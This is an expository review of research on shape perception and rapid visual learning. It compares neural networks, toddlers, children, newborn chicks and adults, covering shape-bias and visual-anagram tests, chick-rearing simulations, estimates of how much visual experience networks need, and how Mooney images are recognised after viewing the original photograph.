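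None of these scores measures how quickly a network learns a new shape. The network that scored 0.90 went through its photographs 300 times, at one simulated month per pass, for about 450 million presentations in all. It was then tested on 16 familiar categories, so it might still need many pictures to learn an unfamiliar object. A network might also learn a new shape quickly without preferring shape to colour or texture. A prototypical network can recognise a new character after one drawing, but Omniglot's drawings don't differ in colour or texture, so this doesn't show that the network would prefer shape. Toddlers who had learned names for colour categories likewise extended those names to new objects without preferring shape.

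### Visual anagrams

The shape-bias score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network whose answers match the shape in 9 pictures out of 100, the texture in 1 and neither in the other 90 scores 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. A network's score can therefore rise because it has become worse at using texture, even if it has become no better at processing shape.

In the usual pictures, the conflicting texture covers the background as well as the object. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background and kept the object unchanged. The scores of ordinary networks then rose about as much as they do after training on repainted photographs.

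An alternative test uses visual anagrams. An image generator produces 16 square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same pieces, so a network that only detects which textures are present can't tell them apart. The test has 72 such pairs, drawn from nine kinds of animal, and a network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would succeed on (1/9)² ≈ 1.2% of pairs.

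| Network | Both pictures correct |
|---|---|
| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with text | 77.8% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels | 61.1% |
| Vision transformer trained on category labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| BagNets, which use only small patches | 1.4% to 5.5% |

The best of the 86 networks came close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. SigLIP and the vision transformer trained on labels were about equally accurate on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal the difference between them. The BagNets' low scores suggest that a network can't solve the anagrams from details where two pieces meet. DINOv2's score fell sharply when Doshi and colleagues stopped patches in its middle layers from exchanging information beyond a short distance, but blocking the exchange between neighbouring patches had little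 effect.

Training on repainted photographs greatly increased the shape-bias score but hardly changed the anagram score. Across all 86 networks, the two scores correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. A high shape bias is therefore only moderate evidence that a network processes whole shapes.

None of the 86 networks had infant-like training, but Lu and colleagues tested its effect on whole-shape recognition in a different way. They used pictures of natural scenes whose elements form a larger abstract shape. ResNet-50 recognised the shape in 8.7% of the pictures after normal training, 14.3% after training on repainted photographs and 36.2% after infant-like training. Infant-like training therefore improved more than the cat-and-elephant score, but the network still missed most of the shapes, which Lu and colleagues say people recognise effortlessly.

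### When another feature is a better guide

If a shape bias comes from experience, it should weaken when something else predicts the category better. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested this with five categories of invented objects. Each object was made of small coloured patches grouped into five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments was its shape. Every category had its own shape and a second distinguishing feature. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the colour and location of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object.

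In each experiment, 25 people saw 300 training pictures for one second each and learned from feedback. Some test pictures had the shape of one category and the second feature of another, and some had only one of the two features. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

When shape and a second feature both predicted the category perfectly, people learned the shape and ignored the second feature, whether it was the patch, the segment or the patch size. In another version, the second feature was always present but a fifth of the training pictures had no coherent shape. People still relied on shape, and when they had only the second feature they were right 18 to 24% of the time, no better than guessing. The exception was the colour of the whole object, where 13 people used colour and 12 used shape when both were perfect predictors, and 18 used colour and 7 used shape when colour was the better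 predictor.

ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on 2,000 of these pictures, did almost the opposite. When shape and the other feature were both perfect predictors, it made some use of shape but relied more on the other feature. When the other feature was the better predictor, it used almost nothing else. Pretraining on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs didn't prevent this, even when Malhotra and colleagues then trained only the last of the network's 50 layers.

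They also calculated what a learner without any bias would do. It counts how often each value of a feature has appeared in a category and estimates the probability of value k as

p(k | category) = (N_k + 1) / (N + K)

where N is the number of pictures of the category so far, N_k is how many of them had value k, and K is the number of possible values. The learner multiplies these probabilities for all the features. Suppose a new object has the shape of category A and the colour of category B. After one example of each, the shape doubles the support for A and the colour doubles the support for B, so the learner is undecided. After 60 examples of each, with the colour in all 60 and the shape in 48, the odds are 61 to 49 in favour of B. This learner uses both features and leans slightly towards the more reliable one, which neither people nor ResNet-50 did.

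Malhotra and colleagues concluded that the shape bias has different sources in people and networks. They argued that the statistics of the training pictures determine what CNNs learn, whereas cognitive limits and earlier biases constrain people. But ResNet-50 preferred the non-shape feature even when shape was just as reliable, so it also had a bias of its own.

The best reply is that people and networks had very different experience. Geirhos and colleagues, and later Hermann and colleagues, had argued that the difference in shape bias comes mainly from the data. Adults have relied on shape for decades, and 300 pictures give them little reason to stop. A person who used only shape could still get 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 84% of the training pictures right, even when the other feature predicted every answer. The network, however, kept training until its error stopped falling. Fixing 49 layers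 also didn't fully preserve its earlier preference, because the researchers had replaced the last layer, which determines how much each of the features from the fixed layers counts.

Two further experiments are harder to explain by experience alone. In the first, Malhotra and colleagues removed the consistent shapes, so only the second feature could help. People reached 99% with the colour of the whole object and 52% with patch size, but they were still guessing with the segment and the patch. In the second, another 30 people learned in advance which feature mattered, saw two examples of it, had three seconds per picture and could earn a larger bonus. The groups with the segment and the patch still did no better than chance. A pilot test had shown that people could see and locate a single patch, so eyesight wasn't the problem. People probably can't hold the colours of five segments in mind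 and compare them across pictures, while a network has no such limit.

This is good evidence that memory limits affect which features people learn, but weaker evidence about the shape bias, because there was no shape to prefer in these experiments. When the alternative was as easy to notice as the colour of the whole object, at least half of the participants chose it over shape. The results may therefore reflect a preference for simple, global features more than a preference for shape.

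The toddlers' training also shows that people can acquire a shape bias from the categories they learn. Adults' shape bias is hard to change, but it could still have been learned. Malhotra and colleagues accept that their participants may have acquired the bias early in life, but object that CNNs don't explain why people keep it. To help answer this objection, researchers could test whether a network that acquires a shape bias from infant-like training keeps it when learning new objects.

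### Children and a network with the same few labels

Qiu and Leong compared how children and a network learned new categories, and tried to follow Firestone's conditions for a fair comparison. The 24 children, aged five to seven, each learned six categories over a video call. For each category, a child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds per pair. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six pairs, saying for example that both objects were "modis" or that only one of them was. For the other pairs, the experimenter just said "Look at these!" The child then picked out the modis from 12 new objects.

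Whether an object was a "modi" depended on its shape, surface pattern or size. In half the conditions, the modi and non-modi in each pair were easy to compare because they differed only in that feature. In the other half, they also differed in irrelevant ways. The network, a small CNN, learned from the same kinds of pairs.

| Feature that defined the category | Children, easy pairs | Network, easy pairs | Children, hard pairs | Network, hard pairs |
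|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100% → 96% | 53% → 80% | 79% → 90% | 60% → 60% |
| Pattern | 100% → 100% | 68% → 90% | 81% → 82% | 72% → 93% |
| Size | 69% → 100% | 91% → 90% | 56% → 48% | 100% → 100% |

Each entry shows accuracy with one labelled pair, then with six. Children did well on shape with a single labelled pair, and overall more labels didn't reliably improve their accuracy. Shape was the hardest feature for the network to learn, and size the easiest. With hard pairs, additional labels didn't help the network learn shape.

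The contrast for shape is large, but the individual figures are uncertain because each of the children's percentages comes from about eight children (144 child-category combinations across 18 conditions). Qiu and Leong also scored the children and the network differently. They counted how many of the six category members a child identified, so by their description a child who called all 12 objects modis would have scored 100%, but they scored the network on both members and non-members.

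The network and the children also received different information. The network's training on unlabelled pairs included a signal for whether the two objects belonged to the same category, which the children never got. This should have helped the network, yet it still did worse on shape. But the children had spent years learning names that mostly go with shape and seldom with size, and Qiu and Leong left the effects of pretraining the network to later work. Feinman and Lake's results suggest that a little practice on other categories defined by shape might change the network's ranking of the three features.

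## Shape perception in chicks, children and networks with limited experience

The children in Qiu and Leong's experiment had at least five years of visual experience, which nobody had recorded. With chicks, researchers can control everything an animal sees before the test because, as *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* explains, chicks can move about on their first day and don't need a parent. Birds and mammals also have similar brain circuits for processing what they see, although these form layers in mammals and clusters in birds.

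### Chicks raised with a single object

Justin Wood, now at Indiana University, raises newly hatched chicks in white plastic chambers 66 cm long and 42 cm wide. Two opposite walls are screens. The chambers contain no solid objects, and the food is grain because a pile of grain doesn't keep its shape. For the first days of its life, a chick sees one virtual object on one of the screens. Chicks tend to stay close to the first conspicuous object they see, as they would to a hen. Wood can therefore test a chick by showing it two objects and measuring which one it stays near.

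Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, report that chicks recognised their object from new viewpoints after seeing only three images of it, each turned 15 degrees from the last. Similarity between the images, as represented in the retina or the first visual area of the brain, could not explain this.

In another experiment, the object had two faces, for example a purple circle and a yellow triangle, and turned once every six seconds. The chicks could later tell it apart from an object with a purple triangle and a yellow circle. Both objects have the same two colours and the same two shapes, so the chicks must have learned which colour went with which shape. This is good evidence that they perceived shape, but it doesn't show that they would group new objects by shape and disregard colour. A chick that disregarded colour would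 have failed the test, because both objects have a circle and a triangle.

In the three experiments of *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, whether the object turned through 60 or 360 degrees. An outline was apparently not enough for them, even though it contains much of the information about shape.

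### A network in the chick's chamber

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested whether a network could learn about shape from what such a chick sees. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, with a two-faced object on the wall. A simulated agent moved to random places while looking at the object, and turned its head in all directions for 9.5 seconds at each place. It recorded ten pictures a second, so the 80,000 pictures it collected amount to a little over two hours of seeing.

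The networks were vision transformers with random starting weights, and they received no labels. Training made the representations of pictures from the same three-frame window (about 300 milliseconds) more similar, and those of other pictures less similar. A common error function for this kind of training is

E = −log [exp(s(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_k exp(s(z, z_k)/τ)]

where z is the representation of one frame, z⁺ that of a frame close to it in time, and the z_k are z⁺ and the unrelated frames. The function s measures similarity, and τ determines how much small differences in similarity count. The error is low when a frame is much more similar to its neighbour than to the rest. Because the view changes a little from one frame to the next, the network has to find properties that stay the same.

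To see what the networks had learned, Pandey and colleagues used 16 objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours. A network's shape score is the average similarity between its representations of objects with the same shape, and its colour score is the average for objects with the same colour. A score of 1 means the representations are identical, and a score near 0 means they have nothing in common.

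Training in the chamber raised a six-layer transformer's shape score from 0.07 to 0.84 and lowered its colour score from 0.90 to 0.06. It now grouped objects by shape, although it had learned from a single object with two faces. The researchers repeated the experiment with a different object and got the same pattern.

### Restricting the views

Pandey and colleagues then changed what the agent saw but kept the number of pictures at 80,000. In one condition they shuffled the pictures. In another, the agent stared at the object instead of turning its head. In the remaining three, it jumped between places instead of moving smoothly; in one of these it could only jump nearer or farther, and in another only left or right. They also trained a CNN with the same goal. The table gives the shape score first and the colour score second.

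| What the network saw | Transformer, 3 layers | Transformer, 6 layers | Transformer, 9 layers | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.18 / 0.78 |
| Full exploration | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.03 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| The same pictures, shuffled | 0.18 / 0.85 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.60 | 0.14 / 0.84 |
| No head movements | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.21 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
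| Jumps all over the chamber | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| Jumps nearer and farther only | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.94 / 0.03 |
| Jumps left and right only | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.03 |

With restricted views, the two larger transformers lost most of their preference for colour but didn't gain one for shape. The researchers concluded that learning about shape requires many different views of an object, linked in time, but not many objects.

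The smaller transformer fits this conclusion less well. Its scores hardly changed when the agent stopped moving its head, and it did best with jumps to the left and right. But only four of ten more copies trained in that condition came to prefer shape, compared with nine of ten after full exploration. So the variety of views made success more likely, but some networks succeeded without it.

The CNN, with its shared filters, did well in every condition except the shuffled one, as the 1992 argument about built-in assumptions would lead us to expect. The conclusion about many views therefore applies mainly to learners that start with few such assumptions.

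The failures after shuffling are weaker evidence than they seem. The network is still trained to treat neighbouring frames as alike, even though they are now unrelated, so shuffling misleads it as well as removing information. Pandey and colleagues also trained two networks that don't use the order of the frames. Both still grouped objects largely by colour, which suggests that order helps, though these networks also differed from the transformers in other ways.

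### Why the networks stopped relying on colour

An object's colour and shape both usually stay the same from one frame to the next, so learning from successive frames would not obviously make a network favour shape. The preference comes from the augmentations, random changes that the researchers made to the pictures during training. They cropped, flipped or blurred pictures, turned some grey and altered the colours of most.

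To measure the effect of each kind of augmentation, they trained transformers on video from cameras worn by adults, using one kind at a time. Without augmentation, the six-layer network had a shape score of 0.05 and a colour score of 0.92. Cropping, flipping and blurring made almost no difference. Turning some pictures grey changed the shape score to 0.79 and the colour score to 0.16, and altering the colours changed them to 0.81 and 0.13. On this video, linked views produced a preference for shape only when the augmentation also made colour an unreliable guide to which frames belonged together.

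This result also qualifies the researchers' claim that a network needs enough adjustable weights to learn about shape. They drew that conclusion after a one-layer transformer remained colour-based despite full exploration of the chamber (0.26 for shape, 0.66 for colour). But when altered colours were the only augmentation, the one-layer network scored 0.84 for shape and 0.15 for colour, so a small network can evidently learn to group these objects by shape under the right conditions.

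Animals don't see artificially altered colours, so Pandey and colleagues looked for a natural substitute for this kind of augmentation. In the human eye, the cones, which detect colour, are concentrated in the centre of the retina, while the rods, which don't, dominate the rest. The researchers imitated this by keeping a small disc of each picture in colour and turning everything else grey. The pictures were 320 pixels wide, and a disc with a radius of 7.5 pixels came closest to the human eye. With that disc and no other augmentation, all the transformers except the smallest became biased towards shape. With a radius of 15 pixels they leaned towards colour, and with a radius of 30 their colour scores were 0.97 or higher.

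The disc that worked covers only π × 7.5² / 320² ≈ 0.2% of the picture. Completely grey pictures worked about as well, so this simple retina probably helps just by removing colour. A more realistic version had blurred and cluttered edges, and its centre moved towards whatever was moving in the scene. Networks trained with it relied on shape even with a radius of 30. On the objects from the chick experiment, however, a three-layer network with the realistic retina showed no preference, at 0.44 for both shape and colour.

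It is unclear how much of this applies to chicks. The researchers modelled the human eye and tested the retinas on video from adults, and chickens, unlike people, have more cones than rods. The chicks also remembered which colour belonged to which shape, while a network with a colour score of 0.06 has discarded most of the colour information it would need to do that. The simulation shows that a network can learn to group objects by shape in a chick's world, but it doesn't reproduce what the chicks did in the two-faced experiment.

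### One example or eighty thousand

Whether the networks learned from one example or from many depends on what counts as an example. They were trained on one object with two faces, using 80,000 pictures of it. They went through the pictures 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations. If we count only one new picture per second, as Huber and colleagues did in one of their estimates for people, the 80,000 pictures become 8,000 examples. At one per minute, there are only 133. The networks had no training examples of any shape that appeared only in the test.

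How many examples a learner has had depends on its task. When a chick recognises its own object from a new side, the earlier views count as many examples of that object. When a network groups new objects by shape, the same views count as earlier experience, comparable to pretraining. The learner doesn't start from a single picture in either case. But two hours with one object is very little experience compared with the million photographs in ImageNet, and it was enough to change which features the networks relied on.

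Wood and Wood's chicks had still less variety to learn from. A chick that walks in front of a screen sees the picture shift, grow and slant, but it never sees a hidden side of the object. Three images 15 degrees apart cover a rotation of only 30 degrees. The chicks' recognition from new viewpoints is therefore hard to explain if a learner needs many views in depth, and easier if it already has some assumptions about space. However, Pandey and colleagues cite simulations in which transformers, but not CNNs, passed the recognition tests that chicks passed and failed the ones that chicks failed.

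### Two estimates for people

Nobody can raise a child in a white box, so researchers have tried to estimate from video how much seeing a network would need to match people. Orhan's first estimate, a million to a billion years, was based on 1,301 hours of video, about half of it from films. After training networks on the video without labels, Orhan fine-tuned them on 13 labelled pictures from each ImageNet category and fitted a straight line:

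accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(hours of video)

Each tenfold increase in video thus adds b percentage points. Two training methods reached nearly the same accuracy with all the video, 42.6% and 43.7%, but the first improved faster as the amount of video grew. The estimates imply that b was about 7 for the first method and 4.6 for the second. At these rates, reaching 90%, Orhan's figure for people, would take almost seven more tenfold increases with the first method, or 0.9 million years of video, and ten with the second, or 1.4 billion years.

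A change of 2.4 points in the slope therefore multiplies the estimate by about 1,500. The number of labelled pictures matters almost as much. Doubling it reduced the estimates to 6,400 years and 2.3 million years. With all of ImageNet's labels and a linear readout, the first method needed 3.9 years.

Orhan's revised estimate of 2.3 years came from a different formula. If n is the amount of video, d the number of weights and r the number of pixels,

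accuracy = (α₁ log n + β₁)(α₂ log d + β₂)(α₃ log r + β₃)

where the αs and βs are fitted to the results. Because the three terms multiply, a larger network with sharper pictures gains more from each additional hour. For a small network and low resolution, this formula again gave estimates of 1 million to 100 million years, so the two papers agree about small networks.

For distorted pictures, the projection was 14.2 years of video, with 25 times as many weights and pixels as the largest network tested. Both projections assume continuous viewing, day and night. Allowing for eight hours of sleep a day, they rise to about 3.4 and 21 years. Most of the video came from adults, and about a tenth came from young children.

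### What cameras on children's heads record

Larger collections of children's video now exist. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), SAYCam has about 400 hours from three children, and the newer BabyView has more than 800 hours from 31. Researchers had already shown that a network can learn to connect words with objects from 61 hours of one child's recordings. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to extend this training to all three SAYCam children, with seven times as much data.

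Video filmed from children's viewpoints has been more useful for perceiving objects than the poor results of earlier networks suggested. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on 868 hours of BabyView video, about three months of a child's waking life. The network receives one frame and a tenth of the patches from a second frame, taken less than half a second later, and has to predict the missing patches. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly show what has moved.

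A network that predicts motion can be used to find objects without any labels. The researchers shift one small patch of a picture and see what else the network predicts will move. If a patch on a cup's handle moves, the rest of the cup should move with it and the table should stay where it is. Separating an object from its background is a first step towards perceiving its shape. The network did this about as well as some systems trained on large numbers of outlines drawn by people, though not as well as the best one. Given a view for each eye, it also judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy.

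Training on 132 hours of video from a single child gave similar results on most tasks, even when the network saw the video only once and roughly in the order the child had lived it. At ten waking hours a day, 132 hours is about 13 days of seeing. But Aw and colleagues compared the network with other computer systems, not children, and did not test whether it could learn named categories. Orhan's estimates are about named categories, so the two results don't contradict each other.

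Video recorded by children also bears on whether seeing many views of an object matters more than seeing many objects. In an earlier diary study, the psychologist Mervis recorded that the "ducks" her one-year-old son encountered were mostly a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, found the same pattern in 87 mealtimes recorded by 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. For categories such as cups and chairs, a single object accounted on average for 48% of an infant's encounters with the category, and the three most frequent objects for 78%.

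Ramirez and colleagues then trained three networks from random weights on six categories, using 1,500 pictures of animal faces or 3,600 of computer-generated objects. In one version, most of the pictures in each category showed the same few individuals, while in the other, all individuals appeared equally often. In every comparison, the networks recognised new individuals slightly better after the uneven training. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of repetition from that of similarity between pictures, and they haven't tested the idea on infants. Still, many views of a few things seem to be at least as good a start as fewer views of many things. Later, the number of things probably matters more, since Sorscher and colleagues found that training on more categories helped a network learn new ones.

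### Children and distorted pictures

If people learned to recognise objects simply by accumulating images, their ability should grow steadily through childhood. Huber and colleagues looked for this growth in 146 children aged 4 to 15, who saw pictures of 16 familiar kinds of object for 300 milliseconds each. The researchers distorted many of the pictures, for instance by turning up to 35% of the pixels black or white.

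Children aged four to six made more errors than adults, but distortion reduced both groups' accuracy by nearly the same proportion. Some of the children's errors had little to do with distortion, since they recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. They recognised aeroplanes almost as well as adults did. Two networks trained on 1.3 million photographs were 15% to 30% less robust than the children, although they had processed about as many images by the two highest estimates for the children. Children also tended to fail on the same distorted pictures as adults. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.36 between people of different ages and 0.13 between people and networks.

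Huber and colleagues concluded that robustness is unlikely to come from accumulated experience alone. That is reasonable for the years after age four, but by then a child has already seen tens of millions of images on their higher estimates, and the experiment can't show what those early years contributed. Researchers also disagree about the age at which development ends. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites evidence that recognition in clutter, noise or unusual lighting isn't adult-like until at least the age of ten. The findings may differ partly because one measure was total accuracy and the other was the proportion of accuracy lost to distortion.

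A complete record of what a child has seen may also underestimate how much material the child has learned from. Huber and colleagues mention that people may create additional training material by recombining memories in imagination and dreams.

### Innate, learned or either

Nativists and empiricists disagree about shape perception, but both accept that genes give a learner some starting assumptions. Nativists think these assumptions are specifically about things like objects, shape and space, while empiricists think they are general and that knowledge of shape comes from experience.

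A nativist can accept every result from the simulated chamber and still deny that chicks learn about shape in this way. Pandey and colleagues say that they found sufficient conditions, not necessary ones. They also gave the network a lot to start with, including a goal that links successive frames, colours that change at random, and an agent that keeps looking at the object from all over the chamber. A chick would need an equivalent of each from the start. The empiricist can answer that none of these is knowledge about shape. Linking successive frames, for instance, would be just as useful for learning about faces or places.

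The best evidence for specific innate knowledge in chicks concerns object permanence, the expectation that hidden objects continue to exist, rather than shape perception. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised chicks in a virtual world where no object ever passed behind another, and the chicks still succeeded in tests of object permanence. Other chicks saw objects jump from one place to another while out of sight. According to *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, a summary on an internet forum, these chicks kept the normal expectation after thousands of examples against it. A learner that simply fits its experience should have given it up. Shape perception could be similarly fixed, although the chicks' trouble with line drawings suggests that it needs at least some suitable experience to develop.

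Aw and colleagues defend a position between the two, which they call architectural nativism. In their view, a brain could start with a design, a learning rule and simple procedures for reading out information such as depth, and learn all of its content from experience. Their network needed the right design too, since it did much worse when the training hid equal parts of both frames. Orhan described a similar choice in 2021. An empiricist could attribute the gap between networks and people to what video leaves out, such as touch and movement, while a nativist could attribute it to evolution. Orhan thought each would have to show that the proposed remedy closes the gap.

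The network results refute one argument for innateness, that seeing only a single object gives a learner too little information to learn anything general about shape. They don't show that chicks or children learn about shape from such limited experience. According to the 1992 argument, a learner could learn a new shape from one example whether its general knowledge of shape was innate or learned. To test which is true of chicks, researchers could raise them with the restricted views from which the larger transformers failed to learn. If the chicks still perceived shape, they would resemble the CNN, which has built-in assumptions about space, more than a learner that depends entirely on varied visual experience.

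## Recognising a degraded picture after one look at the original

People can also learn from a single look when the object itself is familiar. Mooney images, named after the psychologist Craig Mooney, are pictures reduced to patches of pure black and white. Most people can't tell at first what a well-made one shows. After seeing the original photograph, they often recognise the object in the patches, and the effect can last for months.

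To make a Mooney image, researchers usually smooth a grey photograph, then turn every pixel above a chosen brightness white and the rest black. The result still has edges, but a viewer can't tell which ones are boundaries of the object and which are just shadows. Reining, Matthies and colleagues (2026), in *MooneyMaker*, describe software that looks for the smoothing and brightness threshold that disrupt the edges most. If E_T is the set of edge pixels in the photograph and E_M the set in the two-tone picture, the disruption is

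L = ½ · [d(E_T, E_M) + d(E_M, E_T)]

where d(A, B) is the average distance from a pixel in A to the nearest pixel in B. The software also penalises pictures that are nearly all black or all white.

Thirty students each typed what they saw in 54 Mooney images, before and after seeing the original photographs. The images with the most disrupted edges were the hardest to interpret at first, and seeing the photographs helped most with these. But they were still harder to interpret afterwards than the other images had been at the start, so seeing the original makes up for only part of the lost information.

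### What the original adds

Someone who learns a new letter has to remember an unfamiliar shape and judge how much it can vary. In contrast, a person who sees the original of a Mooney image of a camel already knows what camels look like, and mainly learns which patches of this one picture belong to the camel (the figure) and which to the background (the ground).

Bayes' rule, which Fei-Fei and colleagues used for new categories, can also describe this change. An interpretation's probability is proportional to how well it fits the picture multiplied by its prior, meaning how plausible it was beforehand. Suppose there are 50 equally plausible ways to group the patches, and the camel fits them twice as well as any other. Its probability is 2/(2 + 49) ≈ 4%. If seeing the photograph raises the camel's prior to 0.8, its probability becomes 1.6/(1.6 + 0.2) ≈ 89%, although the degraded picture is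 the same.

Teufel, Dakin and Fletcher (2018), in *Prior object-knowledge sharpens properties of early visual feature-detectors*, found evidence that people come to see the picture differently and don't just remember its name. They added faint edges to Mooney images where the photograph had a contour that the Mooney image lacked. After studying the photographs, twelve people became about 21% more sensitive to edges that followed the missing contour, but no more sensitive to edges at right angles to it. However, they had studied each photograph in two separate tasks, so this wasn't the effect of a single look.

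The learning may also extend beyond one picture. In the conference abstract *Flexible Object-Label Associations Following Rapid Perceptual Learning in Patients with Hippocampal Damage*, Giuliano, Heikurinen and colleagues (2024) report showing people three Mooney images of each kind of object, such as three giraffes, along with the originals. Up to a week later, participants were better at naming new Mooney images of giraffes. They might have learned how giraffes generally look in two tones, or the word "giraffe" might just have come to mind more easily.

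### How strong the effect is and how long it lasts

The size of the improvement varies a good deal between experiments. The table compares results from *One-trial perceptual learning in the absence of conscious remembering* (Squire, Frascino and colleagues), *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* (González-García, Flounders and colleagues, 2018) and *Single-neuron encoding of rapidly learned visual information reshapes human perception* (Armendariz, Blumberg and colleagues, 2025).

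| Experiment | Measure | Before the original | After the original | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squire and colleagues | Correct name | 23% (patients), 27% (healthy people) | 46% on average | 1 day to 5.4 months later |
| González-García and colleagues | Correct name | 34% | 86% | Same scanning run |
| Armendariz and colleagues | Participant reports recognising the object | 4% | 83% | Same session |

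The experiments differed in their pictures, their delays and how often people saw the originals. Squire and colleagues showed each original once. Armendariz and colleagues showed the original and the Mooney image back to back until participants recognised the object, which took 1.8 rounds on average. Flounders, González-García and colleagues (2019) showed each original three times in a related experiment, reported in *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*.

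Squire and colleagues also provide the best evidence that a single look is enough. They showed people 40 Mooney images, half followed by the original and half by an unrelated photograph. Naming improved substantially only for the images followed by their originals. The effect is less dramatic than demonstrations with one picture suggest, because people identify some Mooney images without help and sometimes can't see the connection even after seeing the original.

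Five of the participants had severe memory loss from damage to the hippocampus or a larger part of the medial temporal lobe, which people need to remember facts and events. After a week, they could tell Mooney images they had seen from new ones only 61% of the time, while eleven healthy people managed 86% and guessing would give 50%. Yet seeing the originals had improved the patients' naming of the images as much as it had the healthy people's, and the patients' improvement had not shrunk after more than five months. The patient with the worst memory benefited most. With so few patients, the study could have missed a small difference from healthy people, but it shows that the effect doesn't require a conscious memory of the picture.

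The hippocampus does seem to matter when people remember solving a Mooney image. Becker, Sommer and Cabeza (2025), in *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity*, scanned 31 people who tried to identify Mooney images without ever seeing the originals. When a solution came with a stronger feeling of insight, parts of visual cortex changed more, the hippocampus was more active, and people remembered the solution better five days later. This is consistent with the results from the patients, because participants had to remember the picture and that they had solved it, as well as the object's name.

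### Evidence for high-level visual cortex

If the hippocampus isn't necessary, the information from the original must be stored somewhere else. In February 2026, Ayaka Hachisuka, Jonathan Shor, Xujin Chris Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that it is probably stored in high-level visual cortex, the part of the visual system that responds to whole objects. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre that led the research, they first tested whether the effect survived changes to the pictures. Changing the size made no difference, but rotating or moving a picture reduced the benefit.

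If people had stored only the idea of a camel, none of these changes should have mattered, and if they had stored the picture point by point, a change of size should have mattered too. This suggests that they stored something in between. High-level visual cortex is a plausible place for it because neurons there respond to large regions of the visual field. Han and colleagues had found a similar pattern with Korean letters. Blything and colleagues' objection that a picture is harder to see away from the centre of vision may apply here too.

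The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to active brain cells, while people used what they had learned from the originals. Of the areas they examined, only high-level visual cortex represented pictures in a way that matched the behavioural results. Because fMRI is too slow to show which area changes first, they also recorded from electrodes in the brains of patients receiving treatment for seizures. High-level visual cortex showed the earliest changes, at the time the stored information began to help recognition. Shor told WSN (2026), a student newspaper at New York University, that the team had been able to test only 19 such patients in six years.

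It is important to combine behaviour and timing because learning from the original changes activity in much of the brain. González-García and colleagues scanned 19 people with 7-tesla fMRI. They measured the difference between the activity patterns for two pictures as 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the patterns. After people had seen the originals, the patterns for different Mooney images became more distinct, and each became more like the pattern for its original. Seeing the originals had a greater effect in higher-order areas, including frontal and parietal ones, than in early visual areas. The area where activity changes most therefore isn't necessarily where the brain stores the information.

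None of these recordings shows that high-level visual cortex is necessary for the effect. Shor said the next step would be to disrupt activity there and see whether people can still recognise a Mooney image after seeing its original.

### Why recognition takes longer

Armendariz and colleagues recorded from 1,104 single neurons in 13 patients with epilepsy while the patients learned to recognise Mooney images. One neuron in the hippocampus responded to one original picture but not to its Mooney version. After the patient learned to recognise the Mooney version, the neuron responded to that too.

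To test whether this happened more widely, the researchers trained a classifier to tell three pictures apart from the neurons' responses to the originals, then tested it on responses to the Mooney versions. They also did the reverse and averaged the results. Guessing would give 33% accuracy. For neurons in the medial occipital cortex, a visual area at the back of the brain, accuracy reached 49% before learning and 62% afterwards. For neurons in the medial temporal lobe, accuracy was at chance before learning and reached 50% afterwards.

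The match between the two kinds of response came with a delay.

| Brain area | Response to the original | Most similar response to the learned Mooney image | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial occipital cortex | 175 ms | 300 ms | 125 ms |
| Medial temporal lobe | 325 ms | 425 ms | 100 ms |

Occipital neurons started responding to learned Mooney images as early as they did to the originals, but their activity took longer to reach the matching pattern. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe started responding about 110 milliseconds later to the Mooney images than to the originals, perhaps because they respond only after the visual areas have finished. This delay was no longer than the one in the occipital cortex, so it probably arose earlier in the visual system.

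Armendariz and colleagues think visual areas use the extra time for recurrent processing, in which signals pass back and forth between neurons. Some of these signals may be feedback from higher areas of the cortex. Feedback from the medial temporal lobe would mostly arrive too late, since a typical neuron there took 322 milliseconds to respond even to an original. This agrees with Squire and colleagues' findings in patients with damage to that area.

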